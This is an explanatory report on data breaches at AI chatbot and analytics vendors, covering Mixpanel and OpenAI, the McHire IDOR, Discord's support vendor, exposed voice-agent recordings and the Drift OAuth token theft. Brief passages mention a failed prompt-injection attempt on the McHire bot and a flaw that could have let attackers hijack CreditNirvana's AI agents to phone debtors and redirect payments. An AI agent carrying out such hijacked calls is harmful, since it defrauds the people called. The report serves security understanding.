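To find a fault, an engineer needs the error, the software version, the device type and the steps that led to the error. Character.AI's error-monitoring service also received the user's email address and an instruction to record their IP address, and Jazlan and colleagues judged neither necessary for typical monitoring. Faults that only certain messages trigger are a harder case, because the engineer also needs the message. But the chat company already has it, so if the monitoring service's record includes an error number, the engineer can use that number to find the conversation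 in the company's own logs.

An analytics supplier can count users with only a random number for each user that stays the same between visits. The AI company can keep its own list matching those numbers to email addresses, in case it needs to contact users. An intruder at the supplier would then find usage records but no addresses for phishing emails. A support service does need a user's email address, but only once the user asks for help.

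Advertising is the exception. To learn whether an advert brought in a paying customer, the company and the seller of the advert must both be able to recognise that person, and a random number private to one supplier can't be used for that. But they can match users on the sign-up page, before those users have asked the chatbot anything, and leave the tracking code off the chat pages.

Session replay is the hardest type of tracking to make safe. Jazlan and colleagues advise companies to keep it off logged-in conversation pages, or at least to mask the messages and account details. Blanking the page title would not be enough by itself to keep conversation titles private. On Manus, an AI agent service, the analytics supplier Amplitude recorded the text of whatever the user clicked, including conversation titles in the sidebar.

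Some of these leaks are easy to fix. After Bekos and colleagues reported their findings, the legal chatbot TheLawGPT stopped its leak by changing the settings of the tracker responsible.

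## The 2025 Mixpanel breach and OpenAI's API customers

In November 2025, OpenAI analytics records were stolen from Mixpanel, one of its suppliers. The records came from platform.openai.com, OpenAI's site for developers.

### From the text messages to the correction

The attack began with smishing, which is phishing by text message. The message typically seems to come from the victim's employer or a service the victim uses, and links to a fake login page that captures their password. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* says the company detected a smishing campaign on 8 November. It does not say who was deceived, but a Mixpanel employee seems likely because the company reset every employee's password afterwards. CoinLedger, a cryptocurrency tax company, was also a Mixpanel customer. Its *Notice of security incident involving analytics vendor* adds that the attacker used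 "elevated permissions" on a Mixpanel account to export the data.

| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2025 | Mixpanel detects the text-message campaign | Mixpanel |
| 9 November | Mixpanel learns that an attacker got in and exported data | OpenAI |
| 17 November | Mixpanel gives CoinLedger details of the incident | CoinLedger |
| 25 November | Mixpanel gives OpenAI a copy of the exported records | OpenAI |
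| 26 November | OpenAI publishes its notice | OpenAI |
| 19 December | OpenAI amends the notice to include some ChatGPT users | OpenAI |

Neither company has said when the intruder took the data. The first two dates are consistent if Mixpanel's staff noticed the messages on the 8th and learned a day later that one had worked.

OpenAI received its records 16 days after Mixpanel learned of the theft, and published its notice the next day. Mixpanel had earlier told OpenAI that it was investigating. OpenAI gives no date for that first message, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it came shortly after Mixpanel discovered the intrusion. Mixpanel's public statement doesn't explain the 16-day wait, though it mentions a forensic review of login, session and export logs across the affected accounts, which would have taken some time. However, Mixpanel had described the theft to CoinLedger on the 17th,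 eight days before OpenAI received its records.

OpenAI might have been able to warn people sooner. It knew which fields its site sent to Mixpanel, so once it heard of the intrusion it could have told every user of the site what data was at risk. A warning that broad would have alarmed many people whose records turned out to be safe, as Okta's first count of 366 customers did in 2022. But waiting left the people whose data was taken with little reason to distrust an email that quoted their account details. Whether OpenAI knew enough to act depends on what Mixpanel's first message contained, and neither company has published that message.

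Mixpanel announced the breach hours before the US Thanksgiving weekend. TechCrunch's *A data breach at analytics giant Mixpanel* reported that its chief executive, Jen Taylor, did not respond to emails containing more than a dozen questions. The company said it had ended all active sessions, replaced stolen credentials, blocked the attackers' internet addresses and contacted the police. It did not say how many customers or what types of data were affected. *The Breachies 2025* (2025), a list of the year's worst data breaches, gave Mixpanel its "Say Something Without Saying Anything" award for leaving out these details.

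OpenAI said much more, but its original notice was wrong about who was affected. OpenAI described them as API users and answered "No" to the question of whether ChatGPT accounts were affected, according to the copy in AiNews' *OpenAI Drops Mixpanel After Security Incident Exposes Limited User Metadata*. ChatGPT users who relied on the public notice were misinformed for more than three weeks, until OpenAI added on 19 December that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI called this a clarification and said it had notified those users at the same time as everyone else. If so, the mistake did them little harm.

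### Why the file was useful for phishing

OpenAI listed six kinds of information that the file might contain about a person. None of them would give an attacker access to an account, but each could make a phishing email more believable.

| Field | Use to a phisher |
|---|---|
| Name on the account | Addresses the person as OpenAI would |
| Email address | Gives somewhere to write, and often reveals the employer |
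| Organisation or user ID | Suggests that the sender can see the account |
| City, state and country | Makes a false sign-in alert plausible |
| Operating system and browser | Lets the alert describe the person's own computer |
| Referring website | Hints at how the person came to the site |

Suppose the file included the engineer who manages Tarrow's OpenAI account. She gets an email reporting a suspicious sign-in from her own city and usual browser. The email gives the same organisation ID as her settings and asks her to replace Tarrow's API key through a link. Every detail she can check is correct, and she has probably learned to treat correct details as a sign that an email is genuine.

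A phisher could also use the file to choose targets. It listed people who log in to a site for managing API keys, and such a list is harder to find online than names and work email addresses. Many of these people could create or copy a key.

OpenAI recommended multi-factor authentication, which helps if an engineer gives away her password but not if she pastes a working API key into a fake page, because the thief can use the key without logging in. OpenAI also reminded customers that it never asks for passwords, API keys or verification codes by email, text or chat, which is more useful in that case.

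Phishers do use breach notices as a pretext. In September 2026, some users of CoinTracking, a service for cryptocurrency investors, received an email headed "Data Breach Notice: Please refresh API Keys as soon as possible". Schilli (2026) explained in *Security Notice* that the email was fake and that the incident had occurred at Brevo, which delivers CoinTracking's email. The case had no known connection with Mixpanel.

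OpenAI says the intruder did not get chats, API requests, usage data, passwords, API keys, payment details or government IDs. It later confirmed that session and authentication tokens were also safe. OpenAI's account is credible because it examined the records itself, but it had to rely on Mixpanel to hand over everything the intruder had exported.

### Other customers, and a disputed one

At least three other companies, all sellers of cryptocurrency tax software, warned their users about the breach. CoinLedger reported the loss of names, email addresses and approximate locations across two datasets. The attackers took more from CoinTracker, exporting summaries of users' transactions along with email addresses, locations and device details, according to Protos' *OpenAI, CoinTracker user data leaked after third-party hacked via SMS*. Koinly warned its users that their email addresses may have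 leaked. Cryptonews' *Koinly Warning* (2025) covered that message on 23 December, almost four weeks after Mixpanel said it had contacted every affected customer.

The intruder may have been looking for cryptocurrency owners, who are attractive targets for theft. But Mixpanel has never published a list of affected customers, so the pattern could also mean that tax companies were more willing than others to disclose that they were affected.

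Pornhub's case is disputed. On 12 December the site disclosed that an incident at an analytics supplier had affected some of its Premium members. The hacking group ShinyHunters then demanded money, claiming to have 94 gigabytes of data from the Mixpanel breach, containing more than 200 million records of what members had searched for, watched and downloaded. Cyber Daily, citing the news site BleepingComputer, described the demand as part of an extortion campaign against Mixpanel's customers.

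Mixpanel denies that the data came from its November breach. In a statement quoted in TechNadu's *Pornhub Premium User Data Exposed Allegedly Due to Third-Party Mixpanel Breach*, it said that a legitimate employee account at Pornhub's parent company had last accessed the data in 2023. Bright Defense (2025) noted that a small number of former users confirmed to Reuters some details in a sample of the data. This is good evidence that at least some of the data is real, but it doesn't show where the hackers got it.

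Each party has a reason to prefer its own version. Pornhub and Mixpanel would each rather the other had lost the data, and ShinyHunters can frighten Mixpanel's other customers by convincing them that it stole the data from Mixpanel. Mixpanel's explanation also leaves a gap, because someone other than the owner can use a legitimate account. If ShinyHunters is right, Mixpanel still held years-old viewing histories that, according to Mixpanel, nobody at Pornhub had opened since 2023.

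### OpenAI's choice of fields

OpenAI was right that nobody had breached its own systems, but its choices determined much of what the intruder found. A browser reveals some of the stolen fields to almost any site it contacts, but OpenAI almost certainly sent the names and email addresses to Mixpanel itself.

Other customers made different choices about what data to send Mixpanel. Lazzaroni (2026) reports in *Mixpanel* that a French family-benefits office says it uses Mixpanel only with anonymised data, and that Doctrine, a legal research service, says it replaces users' identities with pseudonyms. CoinTracker, however, had sent summaries of its users' transactions. The breach could therefore harm some companies' users much more than others'.

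There is a good case for including customers' names and contact details in the analytics data, as OpenAI did. The customers on its developer site are often businesses, and if one of them keeps failing at the same step, staff need to know which one so that they can offer help. Names in the analytics service let a product manager see this at once instead of looking up each user in another system. If she has to look them up, she may export both lists to a spreadsheet, which creates another copy that could leak. Business contact details are also among the less sensitive kinds of personal data, and OpenAI kept more dangerous material, such as prompts and keys, out of the analytics records.

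This justifies sending Mixpanel something that identifies the customer. It is a weaker reason for sending names and email addresses, because the records also contained organisation or user IDs, and OpenAI could have kept the matching names to itself. Looking up names by ID would have taken OpenAI's staff some time, but that seems a small burden on a site whose users hold API keys.

### What happened afterwards

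OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services and stopped using the company. It also announced wider security reviews of its suppliers and stricter requirements for them. It has not added any results of those reviews to its notice, or said whether it now sends fewer fields of user data to analytics suppliers. If it sends the same fields to a new supplier, a breach there could expose the same kind of data.

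Jon Woodard, a California resident, sued OpenAI and Mixpanel on 1 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) reported that he sought damages and a court order for better security on behalf of thousands of users. OpenAI replied that its terms of use required each user to go to arbitration individually. Mixpanel argued, among other things, that the plaintiffs were OpenAI's customers, not its own. If both arguments had succeeded, people whose data was in the file could have pursued only OpenAI, and only individually. The legal blog Alston Privacy explains that the court decided neither point because the plaintiffs withdrew before responding. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026), published on 11 May, noted that the dismissal was without prejudice, so Woodard can sue again.

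A company called Zebraline Group also sued, and said it had been the target of an attempted deception linked to the breach. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected its claims of breach of confidence and unjust enrichment but allowed it to refile its negligence claim. These details may be unreliable because they come from Rankiteo's *OpenAI and Mixpanel*, a summary of a Bloomberg Law report that wrongly places the breach at OpenAI.

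Zebraline's allegation, which nobody has confirmed, is the closest thing to a public case of someone misusing OpenAI's records. OpenAI said in its notice that it had found no effect on systems or data outside Mixpanel. This is only weak evidence that nobody used the file, because people who receive phishing emails usually can't tell where the sender got their address and may never report the emails to OpenAI.

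Mixpanel disclosed another breach on 4 December 2026. Attackers exploited a flaw in open-source software that its web application used to accept media uploads. According to Mixpanel's timeline, as reported in KBY Technologies' *Mixpanel Breach* (2026), the attack began on 26 November, and staff noticed suspicious activity on 30 November and found the cause on 1 December. Mixpanel began emailing affected customers four days after noticing the activity. It signed out every user, revoked access for outside applications connected through OAuth, and disabled one method that customers' programs used to export data. As of 6 December, it had not said how many customers the attackers reached or whether they took any data.

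OpenAI had stopped using Mixpanel a year earlier, so the attackers should have found no records of its users from after that date. They could have found older records if Mixpanel kept its copy when OpenAI left, but OpenAI didn't mention in its notice whether Mixpanel had deleted it.

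## Data exposures at hiring and customer-service chatbot vendors

Vendors of hiring and customer-service chatbots store information that people chose to provide, such as their work history, home address or billing complaints, whereas the records stolen from Mixpanel were a by-product of running a website.

Someone who applies for a job through McDonald's hiring chatbot sees McDonald's name on the page, but the chatbot's supplier, Paradox.ai, stores the conversation. The applicant may never have heard of Paradox.ai. Tarrow's customers would be in the same position if Tarrow had rented a ready-made refund assistant.

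A hiring or customer-service chatbot has to ask for a name and contact details before it can book an interview or find an order, and the client usually wants a record of the conversation. A successful vendor serves dozens or hundreds of clients, so it holds data on more applicants or customers than any one of them does.

News reports about these vendors tend to lead with one large number, and it matters whether that number counts reachable, accessed or misused records. Reachable records are those an intruder could have opened, accessed records are those someone did open or copy, and misused records are those someone then used for fraud, extortion or similar purposes. A researcher who finds a flaw may open fewer than ten records even when millions were reachable.

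### McHire and the 64 million records

About 90 percent of McDonald's franchisees hire through a site called McHire. Applicants chat with a bot named Olivia, give it their email address, phone number and available shifts, and then take a personality test. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining the site after seeing complaints on Reddit that Olivia's answers made no sense. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, on ian.sh, describes their review.

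They tried prompt injection on Olivia, typing instructions meant to override the developer's. This failed because the bot seemed to have a fixed set of replies.

The login page for restaurant owners had a small link for Paradox's own staff, where Carroll and Curry entered 123456 as both the username and the password. That made them administrators of a test restaurant inside McHire. Everyone on the test restaurant's staff list worked for Paradox, so the password alone gave them no applicants' data.

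To see how the site worked, they applied for a job at the test restaurant and then opened their application from the restaurant's side. Their browser requested the record from Paradox's server by its number, about 64,185,742. They requested a lower number and got the details of a stranger who had applied to McDonald's.

The server did not check whether the record belonged to the restaurant requesting it, a flaw known as an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). Each reply could include the applicant's name, email address, phone number and home address, along with everything they had entered in the application. It also included a token that could be used to log in as the applicant and read the chat.

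The researchers found no public contact for reporting the problem, so they emailed people more or less at random. They notified Paradox and McDonald's at 5:46 pm Eastern time on 30 June 2025, and by 7:31 pm the password no longer worked. The next evening, after the researchers asked again, Paradox confirmed that it had fixed both faults. According to Communications of the ACM, McDonald's said it had required Paradox to act immediately.

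Carroll and Curry wrote that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. They appear to have taken the figure from the record numbers. If McHire numbers its records consecutively from one, the latest number equals the total created, but one person may have several records and some may contain no personal data.

Paradox disputes the figure on that second ground. Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says that most of the chat records were not tied to a candidate and held no personal information. If so, fewer than about 32 million records contained any, but Paradox gave no number. The update also stresses that the system held chats and "NOT job applications", but this distinction matters little to applicants because they gave Olivia their contact details in the chat.

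Far fewer records are known to have been opened. The researchers downloaded seven, five of which contained personal information. Nobody has shown that the data was misused.

Paradox was confident that no other outsider had used the test account, which had been unused since 2019. This is good evidence that nobody else exploited the password, but little evidence about whether anyone exploited the missing check on records. According to Carroll and Curry, anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox there could have exploited the missing check, and restaurants across the chain had accounts. Paradox said that only the researchers had viewed candidates' information, but did not say whether it had searched its logs for other accounts opening records that weren't theirs, or how long the fault had existed. Its penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, had never found the fault.

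Paradox also said that no other client was affected. That is probably true of these two faults, but Krebs on Security (2025) found a separate problem that involved other clients. In late June 2025, malware on a Paradox developer's personal device stole hundreds of passwords, including a seven-digit one that the developer had at one point used for the Paradox accounts of Aramark, Lockheed Martin, Lowe's and Pepsi. The malware also took a login cookie for Paradox's internal systems with a December expiry date.

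Paradox said that few of the passwords still worked and that it had required multi-factor authentication since 2020. Krebs on Security did not report that anyone had used the passwords to take applicants' data, though someone had apparently offered remote access to the developer's device for sale. Paradox had announced in February 2019 that it had passed two security audits. It said its contractors did not have to meet its internal security standards at the time.

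Chattr, another supplier of hiring chatbots to fast-food restaurants, had a similar exposure in January 2024. Researchers posted screenshots that appeared to show applicants' conversations with the bot, interview dates and buttons for accepting or rejecting people. Chattr fixed the flaw a day after the researchers reported it. KFC told 404 Media that Chattr worked with only one KFC franchisee and was not affiliated with KFC Corporation. Applicants who saw KFC's name had little way of knowing this, and KFC's head office may have had no chance to vet a supplier that a franchisee hired on its own.

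### Discord's support agents

Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, disclosed on 3 October 2025 that an intruder had accessed its customer-support records. The breach involved outsourced human support, not a chatbot. But the support desk had collected the same kind of material that a service chatbot does, along with photos of identity documents from users appealing decisions about their age.

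Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) identified the supplier as 5CA, which provides support staff. Discord said the intruder may also have obtained names, email addresses, messages to support agents and the last four digits of payment cards, but not passwords or full card numbers.

The attackers in the Discord breach said they got in through an outsourced support agent's account and stayed for 58 hours, according to TechRadar's *Discord reveals more on data breach*. Attackers took control of an Okta support contractor's workstation in a similar way in 2022.

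5CA at first said that its systems were secure and that the incident "may have resulted from human error", SecurityWeek reported. The company acknowledged in a fuller version of its *Holding statement regarding Security Incident* that one of its employees had obtained information that someone used to enter the client's ticketing system. It suspended the employee but couldn't yet say whether they had cooperated with the attackers.

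Discord and the attackers gave very different figures:

| What was counted | Discord | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | About 70,000 users whose photos may have been exposed | 2.1 million photos |
| People | "A limited number" | 5.5 million users |
| Support tickets | No figure | 8.4 million |

*Discord denies massive breach, confirms limited exposure of 70K ID photos* (Paganini, 2025) gives the attackers' ticket count. Discord counted users and the attackers counted photos, but that can't explain the gap, since each of the 70,000 users would have had to send 30 photos. Discord told The Record that the attackers' numbers were wrong and part of an extortion attempt, and it refused to pay.

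Discord's figure is more credible because Discord had to notify the people affected and answer to data protection authorities, including the UK regulator, which was making enquiries by mid-October (Hersey, 2025, *5CA latest to deny involvement in Discord govt ID data breach*). The attackers could claim whatever they thought would frighten Discord into paying. Still, 70,000 is the number Discord had "identified" within a week of disclosing the breach, and Okta's and GitHub's early counts both changed considerably later.

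Discord said that these users "may have had" photos exposed, but news reports soon dropped that qualification. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reported that hackers had stolen the photos, and by February, Fortune (2026) wrote that hackers had accessed the IDs of more than 70,000 people. Discord confirmed that the intruder saw some of the images, but it never confirmed that all 70,000 users' photos had been opened or copied. The extortion attempt is well established. Neither Discord nor 5CA reported any identity fraud using the photos.

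Discord denied that the breach was its own and attributed it to its supplier, 5CA, which said the attack happened outside its systems. Zendesk, whose ticketing software the attackers said they had exploited, said its platform had not been compromised, according to SOCRadar's *Discord Breach* (2025). All three denials could be true if an intruder used a support agent's valid login. 5CA also says it doesn't handle government IDs, while Discord says 5CA reviewed them. The most likely explanation is that 5CA's staff viewed the ID photos inside Discord's ticketing system through a remote desktop, so 5CA never stored copies. Discord revoked 5CA's access and stopped working with it.

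### Call recordings, credit reports and screenshots

Two exposures in 2026 involved AI agents that talk to customers by phone. In March, *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs* (Fowler, 2026) described three databases that anyone on the internet could open without a password. They held 3.7 million files from the AI assistant of Sears Home Services, an American appliance-repair company, including chats, call recordings and transcripts from 2024 to 2026. The files contained names, home addresses and repair details.

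Fowler reported the databases to Sears' parent company, and public access ended the next day. He could not tell how long they had been open or whether anyone else had found them, so he established only that they were exposed. He also did not know whether Sears or a contractor ran them. Sears had developed the wider system behind the assistant, so the exposure may not have been a supplier's failure.

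The 3.7 million files included 1.4 million call recordings, but Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* described 3.7 million chat transcripts and listed the recordings separately.

CreditNirvana, an Indian company, uses AI agents to help collect debts for lenders. *AI Debt Collection Flaws* (David, 2026) describes two flaws that the researcher Eaton Zveare found in its systems. CreditNirvana had left a secret key in the code of its call centre's web page, where any visitor could find it and use it to access about 315,000 call recordings. Its main platform also accepted whatever username the browser sent without checking the login token. This made 6.6 million accounts accessible, some containing identity cards and full credit reports.

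The company fixed both flaws on 2 June 2026, the day it learned of them. Bureau of AI's *AI debt collection platform CreditNirvana exposed 6.6 million accounts*, which summarises a WIRED report, says Zveare thought the flaws might have existed for years. The data came from three large Indian financial firms. David found no report of anyone else using the flaws. CreditNirvana and its owner did not respond to WIRED.

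Attackers breached Mercor, an AI recruiting company that provides training data to firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic, through the compromised LiteLLM package. In April 2026 Mercor confirmed the breach, which may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

Later that month, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), a machine-written entry in the AI incident log of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The entry lists biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers among the exposed material. The plaintiffs also object to Mercor monitoring them and collecting such data at all. This does not establish that anyone has used the data against a contractor.

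### How far AI was to blame

The OECD's log also includes McHire. The entry, *McDonald's AI Hiring Bot Exposes Millions of Applicants' Data* (2025), classifies the exposure as an AI incident because a chatbot had collected the data, but identifies a weak password as the flaw. The chatbot was the only part of McHire that Carroll and Curry attacked without success.

Recruiting platforms without chatbots have had equally serious leaks through essentially the same fault as at Sears. ITPro reported that the recruiting-software firm TalentHook left 26 million CVs in open cloud storage. Teiss' *HireClick data leak exposes over 5.7 million job applicants* describes the same mistake at another hiring platform, where the storage held more than 5.7 million files, most of them CVs.

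*We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, by Rehme, Piontek and Marx, describes a large organisation's AI assistant that was running with a developers' debugging feature switched on. The feature revealed an administrator's password, which let the researchers read every conversation and uploaded file. They blame pressure to launch quickly, which draws attention to the model and away from everything around it.

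That is plausible for assistants built in the last few years, but the evidence comes from one organisation, and the researchers work for a firm that sells this kind of testing. Haste in the current AI boom can't explain McHire's test account, which Paradox set up in 2019 or earlier and then forgot.

AI has a clearer effect on how much harm an exposure causes. A voice assistant records any speech it picks up, including information a web form would not request. When some Sears customers forgot to hang up, the assistant kept recording for up to four hours and captured conversations unrelated to appliances. The recordings also contain callers' voices, and Fowler cites research that criminals can clone a voice from 30 seconds of audio.

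Exposed conversations also help thieves impersonate companies. A thief with the Sears files could phone a customer, mention their washing machine and appointment, and then ask for a card number. McHire's records showed each application's status, so a thief could have sent a convincing job offer to an applicant who was waiting for one and asked for bank details to set up their pay.

The effect varies, though. Olivia followed something close to a script, and an ordinary application form would have collected much of the same information. The credit reports and identity cards CreditNirvana held would have been just as sensitive at a debt collector with only human agents.

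According to Bureau of AI, one of CreditNirvana's flaws could have let an attacker take control of its AI agents and run his own campaigns. Unlike an ordinary debt collector's database, the agents can make calls, so the attacker could have had them phone people about debts they really owed and ask for payment to a different account.

An assistant may also hold credentials for other systems. Rehme and colleagues found employees' access tokens, still valid and stored in plain text, in the administrator pages of the assistant they tested. One token gave access to the organisation's staff directory, which contained millions of accounts.

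## The 2025 theft of access tokens from the Drift chat agent

Drift is a sales chat agent that hundreds of companies had put on their websites and connected to their other systems. In August 2025, thieves used access tokens stolen from Drift to get into many companies' Salesforce accounts.

### Why a chat agent held the tokens

Drift appears as a small icon in the corner of a web page. Visitors can click it to ask a question or get help. Their answers may be useful to salespeople, so companies that use Drift want them in their CRMs. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025), each company gave Drift an OAuth token so that it could pass the information to Salesforce or another system.

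Salesloft, which bought Drift in February 2024, offered connections to 58 outside products, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations*. One option, Drift Email, connected the agent to employees' mailboxes.

Some of these tokens allowed far more than saving a sales lead. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, but the credential stored at Drift could also read the text of Cloudflare's customer-support cases (Cloudflare, 2025).

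### From GitHub to Drift's cloud

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to investigate, and published a summary of the findings in its *Trust Center*. According to the summary, the intrusion began on 22 March 2025.

Between March and June, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. They downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are jobs that GitHub runs automatically. A guest account can let an intruder back in if the company cuts off their original access. Salesloft hasn't said what the workflows did.

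Mandiant adds in its final summary that the intruder used personal access tokens, which developers create so that programs can work in GitHub on their behalf. The intruder used them to list the secrets stored in GitHub and to copy code and the contents of environment variables.

The intruder then entered the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took the tokens for its customers' integrations.

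CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub, how they moved from there to Amazon's cloud, or why the tokens were stored there. The stolen environment variables described in Salesloft's final summary may have included cloud credentials, which could explain the move to Amazon's cloud, but Salesloft has not confirmed that route. The summary does not explain how the intruder first got into GitHub.

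Salesloft's main sales application ran separately from Drift, and Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance there. More than four months passed between the intruder's first known activity and the first exports, and Salesloft has not reported noticing anything during that time.

### Ten days of exports

Larsen and colleagues, writing for Google, say the thefts from Salesforce took place from 8 August to at least 18 August. Larsen told Cybersecurity Dive that the thief used a program to automate the export for each company.

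According to the timeline from Cloudflare, one of the victims, the thief logged in with the Drift credential late on 12 August and listed the types of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account. Over the next two days, the thief counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how the support team handled cases, and looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow. Cloudflare thinks the thief meant to stay below those limits to avoid detection.

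After a break of about two days, the thief returned and counted the support cases. On 17 August, they copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. Cloudflare used other logs to reconstruct what had happened. Larsen and colleagues saw the same kind of deletion elsewhere and told victims that their logs were intact.

Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had found a security issue and had revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce, but it did not mention stolen tokens. Cloudflare saw no reason to connect the announcement with its own systems until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it on 23 August, six days after the export.

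The announcement also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. This may have been bad advice. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, so customers who reconnected may have given new tokens to a system the intruder could still enter. Salesloft has not reported any theft of those tokens.

### How a support case gives access to another company

Larsen and colleagues judged that the thief mainly wanted credentials. Sales contacts can help with phishing, but a working key can give direct access to a system. The thief searched the exported records for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and Snowflake access tokens.

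Support cases are a good place to find credentials, because customers who want failed software fixed quickly send whatever might help, often including long logs they haven't read closely. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send keys or passwords, but when it searched the cases stolen from it, it found 104 Cloudflare API tokens.

Suppose Tarrow keeps its order history in Amazon's cloud and buys backup software from Pellow, another invented company. Pellow has Drift on its website, but Tarrow has never used Drift.

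1. In May, Tarrow's backup fails. An engineer opens a support case with Pellow and pastes in 200 lines of the program's log. One line contains the complete Amazon key that the program uses to read Tarrow's files.
2. Pellow solves the problem and closes the case, but the text stays in its Salesforce account. Nobody notices the key, so nobody replaces it.
3. In August, the thief uses Pellow's Drift token to export all of Pellow's support cases.
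4. The thief runs a program that searches the text for anything that looks like a credential. Amazon's keys have a recognisable format, so the thief can find Tarrow's without reading the conversation.
5. The thief tries the key and it works. It gives access to the files the backup program could read, including the name, address and order history of every Tarrow customer.

Pellow's Drift token opened a copy of a conversation that contained an Amazon key to Tarrow's storage, which the token itself could not open. Revoking the token on 20 August would not have stopped the attacker from using the key, because the key is a separate credential that keeps working until Tarrow disables it.

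Tarrow has little chance of acting in time unless Pellow warns it. Tarrow could review all its software suppliers and still miss Drift, because Drift was Pellow's supplier. Pellow has to go through its cases before it can say which customers sent it keys. Cloudflare notified its customers on 2 September, 16 days after the thief copied their cases.

Cloudflare also had an easier job than Pellow would, because it was looking for tokens that it had issued and could replace, unlike an Amazon key that a customer pasted into a case. Its count of 104 covers only Cloudflare tokens, so the stolen text may have contained other usable secrets.

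There is some evidence that the thief tried credentials found this way. On 9 August, three days before first logging in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the thief tested an API token that appeared to belong to a Cloudflare customer, but the token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the thief got it, but suggests it could have come from another Drift customer. The timing would allow this, since the exports had begun on 8 August.

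Cloudflare found no suspicious activity involving the 104 tokens, and none of the victims discussed here has reported that the thief used a pasted credential to enter a customer's systems. But these companies, like CircleCI, can't see when a key is misused on another company's systems.

### The changing account of the scope

For the first eight days, Salesloft told customers that the problem concerned only Salesforce. Its 20 August announcement said customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. A fuller statement, which IT Brew (2025) dates to 25 August, said the company had "determined" this. Google's first advisory, published the next day, repeated the assurance.

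Google withdrew it on 28 August. Larsen and colleagues now told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The thief had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The thief could access only mailboxes that someone had connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same companies.

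Salesloft's assurance had been wrong from the start, because the thief had read those mailboxes 11 days before the first announcement. It could have misled Elastic, a search-software company whose Salesforce account was untouched and which nobody had notified of a problem. Elastic investigated anyway and found that one mailbox had been exposed through Drift Email. According to *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a website that tracks the victims' statements, a few of the emails contained credentials that might still have worked.

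Reports differ on how much further the thefts went. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the thief had stolen valid tokens for hundreds of services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. That figure doesn't fit well with Salesloft's list of 58 integrations. In its advisory, Google said only that tokens for every connected service might be compromised. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant told CyberScoop that investigators had seen evidence of other affected platforms but did not name them.

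Former customers were also at risk, because a supplier's access can remain after a customer stops using its product. SpyCloud, a security company, had stopped using Drift before the theft but learned that someone might have used a Drift token to reach its Salesforce data. It cut off the token only after hearing about the incident. Secureworks, another security company, had removed Drift and all its connections in April 2025, according to its parent company, Sophos (2025). Sophos still used Drift but had never connected it to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its own customers' data.

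The wider scope also made the repair harder. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the keys that identified Drift to other services, but customers who had connected Drift to another product with an API key had to revoke that key themselves in the other product. Salesforce disabled Drift's connections to Salesforce products, including Slack, and temporarily disabled those of Salesloft's main application. On 5 September, Salesloft took Drift offline, and the chat agent disappeared from customers' websites until the 16th.

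### What five victims reported

Many of the companies that published accounts sell security products. Curry (2025), in *Salesloft Driftのサプライ チェーン インシデント*, described the losses at Zscaler. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) is the shortest of the five accounts. Proofpoint's *Salesloft Drift Supply Chain Incident Response* confirmed that an intruder had viewed "certain information", and the company gave details a few days later in CRN's *Proofpoint, Tenable, CyberArk Impacted In Third-Party Salesforce Breach*. Tenable also published a statement.

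| Company | Data taken or viewed | Secrets found | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Text of support cases and customers' contact details | 104 Cloudflare API tokens | Replaced the tokens, disconnected all outside services from Salesforce, and began reconnecting them with new secrets |
| Zscaler | Contact details, licensing and commercial information, text from some support cases | None reported | Revoked Drift's access, replaced other API tokens, tightened identity checks on support calls |
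| Palo Alto Networks | Mostly contact details, sales records and basic case data | Not stated, but a few customers may have had more sensitive data exposed | Disconnected Drift and contacted those customers |
| Proofpoint | A small number of customer employees' names and work email addresses | None reported | Deactivated and disconnected Drift |
| Tenable | Contact details, subject lines and opening descriptions of support cases | Not stated | Replaced credentials, removed Drift and hardened its Salesforce account |

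Of the five companies, only Cloudflare reported how many secrets it found, and it described its search in the most detail. Customers of the other four may also have pasted keys into support cases. The data stolen from Tenable included the opening descriptions of cases, where customers explain the fault, but Tenable didn't say in its statement whether it had searched them for credentials.

Curry published Zscaler's account on 30 August and added details of the stolen support cases on 3 and 7 September. He calls the stolen text "case header content", but the fields he lists include the description, the resolution notes and "Data Collected", any of which could hold part of a log. Zscaler says the data contained no passwords and no credentials for its own products or systems. That leaves some doubt about whether it contained other kinds of key, such as a customer's key for Amazon.

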